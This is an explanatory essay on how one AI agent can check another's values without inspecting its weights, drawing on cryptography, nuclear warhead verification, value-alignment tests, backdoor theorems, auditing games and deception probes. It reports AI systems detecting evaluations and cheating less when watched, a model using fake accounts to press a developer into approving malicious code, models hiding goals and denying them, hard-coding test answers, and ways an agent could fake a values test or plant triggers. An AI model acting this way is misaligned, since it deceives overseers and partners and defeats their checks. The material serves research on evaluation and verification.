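# How one AI can check another's values without opening it up

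## The problem of checking an agent you cannot open

An AI agent that could gain by working with another AI agent needs evidence of the other's values, meaning what its choices aim at across situations, including untested ones. Theorists often model values as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. An agent's values are not visible from the outside, and the agent (or the company that owns it) usually has good reasons to keep a stranger from inspecting its internals. Most of the proposed ways around this come from fields that developed separately from AI, chiefly cryptography, game theory and nuclear arms control.

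### When a check is worth having

Suppose agent A can entrust a task to agent B. A gains 2 if B is honest, loses 8 if B is not, and gets 0 if it refuses to trust B. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being honest. Trusting B is then worth 2p − 8(1 − p) = 10p − 8 on average, so A should trust B only if p is above 0.8. At even odds, A would lose an average of 3 by trusting B, so it refuses even when B is honest.

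A check can make the deal worthwhile for A. Assume that an honest agent always passes and that a dishonest one passes with probability f. Starting from even odds, a pass raises A's probability that B is honest from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5f), or 1/(1 + f), which exceeds 0.8 only when f is below 0.25. If f is higher than that, A should refuse whatever the result, so running the check is wasted effort. If f is below 0.25, trusting B only after a pass is worth 1 − 4f to A. A perfect check is therefore worth 1, and one that a tenth of dishonest agents pass is worth 0.6. A should never spend more on running a check than the check is worth.

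The 25% limit assumes even prior odds. If A thinks that only one agent in ten is honest, f must be below 1/36, a little under 3%. A check can still be useful if it fails some honest agents, because the ratio between the two pass rates determines how much A's odds change. At even prior odds, an honest agent must be more than four times as likely to pass as a dishonest one.

Repeating a weak check may not make it much stronger. Three independent checks that each let through half of the dishonest agents would together let through an eighth. But an agent that has worked out what one test measures will probably pass the next one for the same reason, and in that case three tests catch few more dishonest agents than one.

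### Why B refuses to be opened

The most direct check would be for B to hand over its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, but even an honest B has reasons to refuse.

Anyone who can read all of a model's weights can copy them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI developers limit outside auditors' access partly because they fear leaks. Withholding the weights does not always prevent a leak, because an outsider may be able to reconstruct them from some internal readings, such as the product of a weight and the signal that feeds into it.

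Full access also makes B easier to attack. With B's weights, A can calculate which change to an input will make B fail, while an outsider would have to guess. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, began as attacks that researchers computed on an open model and then carried over. If B lets a possible rival read its weights, the rival can later use them to manipulate B.

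B's values also include how badly it wants the deal, so if A could read B's utility function, it would learn the worst terms B would accept and could offer only those. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes how self-interested agents have an incentive to misreport what they want when their interests partly conflict. Even if B has nothing to hide about its honesty, opening its weights could expose its reservation price.

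A therefore learns rather little from a refusal. If honest and dishonest agents refuse inspection about equally often, the odds that the other agent is honest are about the same after a refusal as before. States face the same problem, which Harack, Trager and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state could demonstrate its compliance with a treaty by being more open, but it believes that this openness would make it less secure.

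Inspecting a model can also change it. One way to probe a model is to fine-tune it (train it a little further) and see how it behaves. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a large language model's safety behaviour. If A did this to B and B then misbehaved, A would learn something useful about what B's weights can be turned into, but not what B would have done if left alone. A could experiment on a copy instead, but B's first concern was to avoid giving A a copy.

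### Degrees of access, and some terms

With black-box access, A can only send B inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, A can also read B's weights, code and internal activity. Casper and colleagues draw the lines slightly differently. They count fine-tuning as part of white-box access and put source code, training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. They also describe intermediate levels. The most interesting one here is "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model, but only through an interface that keeps the parameters on the owner's servers. For two wary agents, this would ease the worry about being copied. It would do less to ease worries about revealing weaknesses or losing bargaining position, because the auditor still sees the results. And if B operates the interface, A has to trust that the results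 come from the real model.

Human auditors have been moving along this scale toward more access. At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models were black-box. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the text a model writes before it answers. These companies had agreed to work with METR, whereas two agents that meet as strangers would have less information about each other.

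In such a check, the prover is the agent that wants to be believed and the verifier is the agent that checks. Harack and colleagues, who apply these terms to states, point out that some agreements require each party to be both at once. The predicate is the exact yes-or-no statement that the check establishes, such as "this model scored at least 99% on these questions". Much confusion comes from reading a predicate as a larger claim. The 99% score is a different statement from "B is honest", which nobody currently knows how to check.

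A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes some data without revealing it. To commit to its weights, B combines them with a secret random number, runs the result through a hash function (a fixed procedure that turns any file into a short string), and gives A the string. A can learn nothing useful about the weights from it. If B later reveals the weights and the random number, or proves something about them, A can confirm that they have not changed, because finding a second file that produces the same string is computationally infeasible. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses commitments in this way for a treaty system that would track warheads without intrusive physical inspections. It combines them with a kind of zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The commitment alone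 does not show whether the weights are any good or whether B is running them.

### Seeing each other's source code

Much early discussion of cooperation between advanced AIs assumed that they would inspect each other's source code. Dai (2008), in a mailing list post titled *trade or merge?*, already doubted that this would be easy. He thought two AIs might do better to build a joint successor and watch each other build it, because checking a new machine during construction seemed much easier than proving what code an existing one runs.

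Forum discussions kept returning to a blunter version of the question, which was how a recipient could be convinced that the sender is running the file they sent, since anyone can send a file. One answer was to investigate this like any other physical fact, by attaching an instrument to the processor, reading out the memory, working out the program and proving things about it. The objections were practical. The owner might have tampered with the instrument, or might replace the memory's contents an hour later. A large AI runs across many machines, so there is no single device to inspect. Logs could show that a certain program ran, but could hardly show that no other program was running beside it. And the "source code" of a modern neural network is perhaps a hundred lines of program and several billion numbers, and nobody can tell what the network intends by reading them.

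These objections challenge three different steps in deciding whether to trust B. A must establish which model it is checking, what is true of that model, and whether the same model will act later. B can defeat the check at any step. It can present a well-behaved model that it never uses, pass a test that has little bearing on honesty, or pass a good test with its real model and switch to another once A has handed over the task. A's doubts about the steps also compound. If A is 90% sure of each step, treats the three as independent and assumes the worst whenever one fails, its overall confidence is about 73%, and it should refuse. It would need to be roughly 93% sure of each step to hand over the task.

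All of this concerns information, which is sometimes not enough. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperation that fails because the parties know too little from cooperation that fails because they cannot bind themselves. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of the second problem: both players know all the payoffs and would gain if both cooperated, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. If A learned for certain that B's values favour cheating on this task, only a change in B's options or incentives could make B cooperate. One way to change them is a behavioural commitment, meaning a binding promise about future actions. This differs from a cryptographic commitment, which only fixes data.

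### What warhead inspectors worked out

Arms control has a similar problem. A state that has agreed to dismantle warheads must show inspectors that the warheads it presents are real without revealing how to build one. The older solution was an information barrier, a device that measures the object and displays only a green or a red light. Both parties have to trust the device, and each worries that the other has tampered with it. The nearest counterpart in computing is the secure enclave, a region of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter.

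Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never recording the secret in their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number without revealing it. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob compares the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, and since Bob never knew the starting number, he learns almost nothing else about the bags. If the bags differ, Alice's best hope is to rig one pair to make up the difference, but there is only a one in ten chance that Bob will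 leave that pair uncounted.

In the version the three published in 2014, neutron detectors replace the buckets. The host state privately preloads each set of detectors with the complement of a warhead's neutron image, so that the preload and the image add up to the count an empty beam would have given. The inspector then decides at random which set goes with which object. A genuine warhead produces a flat image containing only noise. A host with a fake can prepare a preload to match it, but cannot know which object will get that preload.

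Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this on stacks of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. The matching stack produced the flat result. The detectors clearly exposed a stack with its left and right sides swapped, and stacks with one steel cube added or removed. Replacing a single steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, though chance alone would produce a deviation that large only about 1.3% of the time. They calculate that if a mismatched measurement goes undetected one time in ten, a cheating host with ten objects escapes a round with probability 0.19, which is just good enough to be useful by the standard of A's bet. Repetition does help here, because the inspector makes a fresh random choice each time, and the probability of escaping two rounds is under 4%.

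In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues estimate that each measurement takes tens of minutes to hours. They also warn that any failed test, even one caused by a slight misalignment, exposes part of the preload and therefore part of the secret.

Their more basic objection is that the protocol shows only that the objects match one another. The objects could all pass even if they were all empty containers. To conclude that they are warheads, the inspector needs at least one known to be real, which Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) calls the "golden warhead". The inspector could plausibly get one by picking it from a missile on active duty, since a state that relies on its deterrent has every reason to keep real warheads there. The inspector must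 then keep that warhead under guard between inspections.

No AI can serve as this kind of reference for values, because none is known to have good values in the way that a warhead on a deployed missile is known to be a warhead. A long record of good behavior is weaker evidence, since an agent waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would also behave well. It is also unclear what B would have to match, because models with the same values can have entirely different weights, and a small difference in weights can change behavior on the one input that matters. Comparison does work if B claims to be an exact copy of a model that A already trusts, but A still needs grounds for trusting that model.

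Without a reference object, inspectors fall back on what Glaser and colleagues call the attribute approach, in which the parties agree on a list of properties and check those. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a scheme. It checked that plutonium was present, that its mass met a minimum, and that its isotopes fell within set limits. But once the parties fix the thresholds, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will go unnoticed. A predicate about an AI's values has the same weakness if B knows what it is.

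## Testing values through questions and observed behaviour

The easiest check needs only black-box access. AI A asks AI B what it would do in various situations, or observes what it does, and infers B's values from the answers or behaviour. Robotics researchers have developed a detailed version of this method, which works well when its assumptions hold.

### A driver's test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a short, fixed set of questions, like a driver's test, that shows whether any given agent's values fit the tester's. They model values as a reward function, which gives every situation a number, and assume this number is a weighted sum of features that both the tester and the agent recognise. The tester knows its own weights. An agent counts as aligned if its behaviour scores as high as possible under the tester's reward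 function from every starting point, and as approximately aligned if it falls short by no more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose A's reward is money minus 2 times harm, and A thinks B uses the same formula with a different weight, h, on harm. A offers B a deal that brings 3 units of money and 1 of harm. B accepts, so 3 − h is positive and h is below 3. A then offers 1 unit of money for 1 of harm. B refuses, so h is above 1, which puts it between 1 and 3 after two answers.

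Each answer rules out all the possible weights on one side of a boundary, leaving a half-space. To build a full test, Brown and colleagues first compute the best behaviour under the tester's reward. In every situation, they then add up the features that would follow from a best action and from an inferior one, giving later features less weight in the sum. The difference between the two totals defines a half-space of weights that favour the better action. A rational agent whose weights lie in all of these half-spaces will choose only actions that the tester considers best.

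Most of the comparisons are redundant. If A had also offered 5 units of money for 1 unit of harm, B's acceptance would have shown only that h is below 5, which A already knew. To find redundant questions, Brown and colleagues remove the constraint that one question places on the weights, then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether the remaining constraints already guarantee it. If they do, the question is redundant. In a small grid world where the agent should reach a goal and keep out of the water, two questions are enough.

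Whether "between 1 and 3" is precise enough depends on the deals B will be offered. If every deal offers less than 1 or more than 3 units of money per unit of harm, B will choose as A would. But if B's weight is 2.8 and it is offered 5 units of money for 2 units of harm, it will refuse a deal that A values at 1. An approximate test tolerates errors up to a set size. Here, an agent that gave both answers truthfully can leave A worse off by at most 1 per unit of harm in any single deal, so A can judge whether more questions are worth asking.

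The main theorem covers four kinds of question. The tester can ask for the weights, the reward in particular situations, the long-run value of situations and actions, or which of two courses of events the agent prefers. All four allow an exact test if the agent is rational, shares the tester's features and answers from the reward it actually pursues. Asking for the weights takes one question. With k features, k well-chosen questions about rewards are enough for the tester to solve for the weights.

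Watching what the agent does gives weaker evidence. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, since an agent that acts at random might choose correctly every time. With two options per question, such an agent would answer all ten questions in a ten-question test correctly about once in a thousand attempts.

A second theorem looks far more powerful, because a tester who can build any test world needs only two, and a pass then applies to every environment with the same states and rewards. In each world, the agent can stay in its current state or gamble between the best state and the worst. Suppose the tester rates a state at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a tolerance of 0.05. In the first world, the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and an aligned agent turns it down. In the second, the chance is 65%, and an aligned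 agent takes it. An agent that does both must rate the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The count of two is slightly misleading, because each test collects the agent's choice in every state.

The experiments were small. In random grid worlds, tests based on agents' weights or preferences classified every agent correctly, while tests based on single actions passed some misaligned agents. In a driving simulation where a program played the human, the best tests were fully accurate, and one needed only six of the 100 questions collected. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. If its error rate were the same for aligned and misaligned agents, a pass would multiply the odds of alignment by about 2.6, but A needs a factor of more than four when starting from even odds.

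### An agent that knows the right answers

Now let B's weight on harm be 0. B would take any deal that brings money, including 1 money for 1 harm, so it fails if it answers truthfully. But B can work out what an agent with a weight of 2 would say. It says it would accept the first deal and refuse the second, and A again concludes that h is between 1 and 3. More questions would narrow the range around 2 and make A more confident in a false conclusion. The test measures whether B knows what A wants, and most agents capable enough to be useful will know that.

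A can make pretending expensive by making the offers real. An agent that gives harm a weight of 2 loses nothing by refusing 1 unit of money for 1 unit of harm, but an agent that gives it a weight of 0 loses 1 unit of money with each refusal. If B has a weight of 0 and could gain 8 units by cheating on the main task, nine refusals would cost it more than it could gain. For this to work, A must know roughly what B stands to gain, including from any later tasks that a good reputation would bring. A must also provide real money and accept real harm whenever B takes an offer.

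The original test is still useful if neither agent has a motive to pretend. Brown and colleagues suggest that it could help show whether two robots can work together. Two machines with the same owner could also use it to find an unintended mismatch in their values before it caused trouble.

### Why honest behaviour leaves values open

Even if B is entirely honest, A cannot determine B's values from its behaviour alone. Ng and Russell showed in 2000, as Brown and colleagues recount, that infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good and so fits whatever A observes. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the agent to strictly prefer the right actions, since an indifferent agent might do the right thing today and something else tomorrow.

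Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward changes no choice. More varied observation removes some of the rest. For example, an AI that gives harm a weight of 1.5 relative to money and one that gives it 2.5 make the same decisions until they are offered a deal such as 2 units of money for 1 of harm, which only the first would accept.

A faces a deeper problem if it cannot assume that B is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied machines that learn what humans want, but their argument applies to any agent. They split the agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. B's two answers fit an agent that wants money, dislikes harm and chooses well. They fit equally well an agent that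 hates money, enjoys harm and always picks the option it likes least. They also fit an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed list of rules. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Watching B in more environments does not help, because these explanations predict the same behaviour in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of B's behaviour does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the harm-lover who always chooses badly is about as simple as the harm-averse expert. The rule-follower is probably simpler than a realistic account, which has to describe B's particular biases as well as its goals. These results depend on the programming language,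 and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for them in "reasonable" languages without a full proof. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake that cannot come from observation alone.

A would not need to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour if it knew what B does in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume for the sake of argument. In practice, A has seen only a sample of B's behaviour and wants to know B's values in order to predict the rest. Suppose B once accepted 1 unit of money for 1 unit of harm. If that was a slip, B should do it less often when it has more time to think, whereas if B cares little about harm, more time will make it better at finding such deals.

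### What a finite test can miss

A could estimate how much damage B will do instead of checking its values. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong that estimate can be. The example compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers, which are inputs that make it misbehave. Triggers are rare in the test but common in real use. If no test question is a trigger, the two models produce the same transcripts, and the evaluator can only guess which one it has.

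Let q be the share of triggers among test questions, d their share in real use, and L the extra loss on a trigger. After m randomly drawn questions, any estimate of average loss in use has an expected error of at least (dL/4)(1 − q)^m for at least one of the two models. Suppose one test question in 10,000 is a trigger, half of all real tasks are, and L is 1. After a thousand questions, the expected error for at least one model is still at least 0.11, while the true difference in average loss between the models is 0.5. Longer tests eventually work because they are more likely to include a trigger. If one question in 1,000 is a trigger, about 3,000 questions give a 95% chance of including at least one.

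In the worst case, choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help. Srivastava scatters the triggers with a hash function, so every question has the same chance of hitting one, however the evaluator picks it. But triggers scattered this way are as rare in real use as in tests, so the guaranteed error is much smaller. Triggers can be almost absent from tests and constant in use, even against a clever evaluator, only if someone supplies them deliberately. In Srivastava's construction for this case, the model misbehaves only when the input contains the solution to a puzzle that requires a secret key. If such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no evaluator with feasible computing power can distinguish this model from one without the trigger. The danger to A is fairly narrow, because A sets the tasks itself and has no reason to include the solution. But an accomplice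 of B could hide the solution in a document that B reads while working.

Srivastava builds these models to defeat the evaluator and does not claim that ordinary training produces them. A needs to know whether real models have a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. The most obvious possibility is a model that changes its behaviour when it sees no sign that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

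In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. They asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. For a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

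Those models are no longer the leading ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of the runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on these findings. This does not show that the model concluded it was being evaluated or that it acted differently.

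Anthropic's own audit of the same model comes closer to that question. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, the company found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published before that model's release, listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

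A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If A rejected any model that cheated at least once in ten independent runs, a model with Fable 5.2's rates would pass about 48% of the time with the added line and under 2% of the time without it.

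A model may behave well in a test because it was trained well or because it detects that it is being tested, and well-informed evaluators can disagree about which explanation is right. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when investigators examined the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

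In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found that, in simulated replays, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A questionnaire about harm would have missed this. In other runs, the model argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. If honest agents seldom fail a test and dishonest ones often recognise it, A learns much more from a failure than from a pass.

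In A's bet, whether a pass justifies trusting B depends on how often a dishonest B would recognise the test. If a dishonest B passes only the tests it recognises, a pass doesn't justify trust when B recognises a quarter or more of them. If B also passes a tenth of the tests it doesn't recognise, that threshold falls to a sixth.

The scores that Li and colleagues report give a rough recognition rate if we assume that the models' ratings of tests and of real tasks follow bell curves of equal width, and that B is prepared to mistake 10% of real tasks for tests. The weakest of the 12 models would then recognise about 39% of tests and the strongest about 67%, so all of them would exceed A's limit. The study prompted the models with a direct question, and Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answered honestly,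 which nobody has tested, and Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing what they know. B also has reason to be suspicious, because it would lose one chance to cheat if it mistook a real task for a test but would be exposed if it mistook a test for a real task.

### Drawing the test from real tasks

A could draw its tests from real work instead of writing them. If test questions and tasks come from the same stream, triggers are equally common in both, which removes the difference that Srivastava exploits. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because Srivastava shows that testing on a close substitute adds an error of at most the mismatch times the loss gap. Suppose the tests never include a kind of task that makes up one in 20 real tasks. In A's bet, the loss gap between honest and dishonest handling is 10 units,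 so this mismatch could hide an average loss of up to 0.5 units, half the value of a perfect check.

It is hard, however, to make a test closely resemble real use. Two of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues used draw on real software problems and real professional work. When questioned, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, almost always attributed a practical motive to these tasks, but it usually identified the same transcripts as coming from an evaluation. OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having a new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that how test-like these conversations looked still depended partly on which model had written the originals, even after they regenerated the last nine messages.

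A can give B real tasks instead of imitations and check a random sample afterwards. B can't tell which tasks will be checked, because A chooses them only after B has acted. A must be able to judge the finished work, and it bears the consequences of whatever B does wrong in the meantime, so it will want to start with small tasks. But B can see how large a task is and save its cheating for a large one, so A would have to risk 8 units to see how B behaves when 8 units are at stake.

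Spot checks work best when the tasks are of similar size and keep coming. If B expects to lose future work when A catches it cheating, it has a reason to behave well whatever its values are. A gets good behaviour for as long as it keeps checking, but learns little about what B would do if the checks stopped.

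## What inspection of a model's insides can establish

The best case for A is that B drops its objections and gives A its weights, its code and permission to run any experiment on a copy. A method that protects B's secrets can at most give A the result of an inspection that A could have run with this full access. So if no inspection with full access would show whether B is honest, running one behind encryption or inside sealed hardware won't show it either.

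### Why no test works on every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as never betraying a partner. Rice's theorem holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of how the code is written.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI. If a perfect checker existed, an opponent could write an agent that contains a copy of it and runs that copy on the agent's own code. The agent would cheat if the verdict was "honest" and behave well if it was "dishonest". The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

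The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone who reads a one-line program that always prints "no" can confirm that it will never print "yes". A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can also be useful, provided A is willing to turn away some honest agents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that undecidability counts against a general procedure for certifying alignment, but that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify. Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. If A can require B to supply a proof, A does not have to be able to analyse every agent it might meet.

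The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to real models, because it concerns programs with unlimited memory. A network with fixed-size inputs always stops after a fixed amount of computation, so A could in principle try every input. But a message of just 20 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

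In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found a similar pattern for transformer encoders, close relatives of the networks behind today's chatbots. They asked whether at least one input would make a given network output "accept". No algorithm can always answer this for the idealised encoders that theorists study. If the network stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, an algorithm exists but can take exponentially long.

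Melo and colleagues also describe an easier option, which is to filter the network's outputs without proving anything about the network itself. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe one. The combined system's outputs therefore always pass the judge's check, whatever the network does. A judge that blocks payments above a limit takes a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises betrayal.

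### Backdoors that full access cannot reveal

If A settles for less than a proof and searches B's weights for anything suspicious, the search can fail completely, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their setting, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company can plant a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key get the output they want by changing an input slightly. In their example, a bank's loan model approves any application once someone has adjusted the last digits of the amount requested.

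Their black-box theorem applies to any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a backdoor such that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. In their white-box theorem, the client can see all the weights and the training data, yet no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The white-box theorem assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, and it covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer.

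Nobody has proved as much for a large language model trained in the ordinary way. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to networks with many layers, but only if the first layer is random and stays fixed during training, and the other layers meet a smoothness condition. Their backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They point out that an earlier extension to language models relies on a way of scrambling code that is far too slow to use. Its proof also requires even the clean models to contain scrambled code.

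Where the white-box theorem applies, searching B's weights and finding nothing does not change A's odds that B has a backdoor, though none of this is evidence that B has one.

The theorem also limits what A could learn from B's training history. In the white-box case, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Proof that it used the agreed algorithm and data would therefore not rule out the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together.

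Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers, which cancels out u. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. They prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers lie close to certain mathematical functions, such as linear ones, but dealing honestly with a partner has no known structure of this kind.

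### Audits for hidden objectives

The theorems are about backdoors planted by a skilled adversary. Researchers study what inspection finds in less extreme cases by running auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and another tries to discover it.

In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its training rewards (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed had only black-box access (FAR.AI deception team, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, 2026). In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. These results favour white-box access, but a game with four teams cannot separate the effect of access from the effect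 of skill.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the game more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to confess it. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and in most runs had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

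With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many pieces of raw text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which do use the internals, helped much less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they succeeded in 46.9% of runs on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points.

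Some white-box tools found the right clue. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, and a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator still kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

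Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's leading models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may use the tools better. The best black-box tools also require control over the exact text the model receives, which an owner can withhold by offering only a chat window.

The best tool missed 42% of the hidden behaviours, well above the 25% that A can tolerate at even odds. It found 87% in the easiest group of models, but the average across all tools was 22% in the hardest group, and A would not know which group B resembled. Allowing ten guesses also overstates the investigator's ability, since it would submit ten guesses about an honest model too. All these behaviours came from narrow extra training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

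### Probes for deception

A could also use a probe to look for signs that B is lying, without guessing what it is lying about. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. The simplest kind computes its score as a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to examples of honest and dishonest answers. A probe needs the activations but not the model's weights, so it requires only what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls grey-box access. Secure hardware might keep even the activations private.

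Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The wording of a denial doesn't show whether it is a lie, because a model without the goal could truthfully say the same thing. On five of the eight, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. In the best case, the probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 2% of the honest denials. Passing that probe would multiply the odds that B is honest by about 16, which is more than the factor of four that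 A needs.

The model behind that result also produced the worst failure. It steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if its instructions labelled them as enterprise users. When it told users labelled as free-tier that it had no such goal, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, no more than its rate of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, B could honestly deny having a hidden goal, pass A's probe, and pursue the goal later in a different context.

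It is also unclear how much access to the models' internals helped the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

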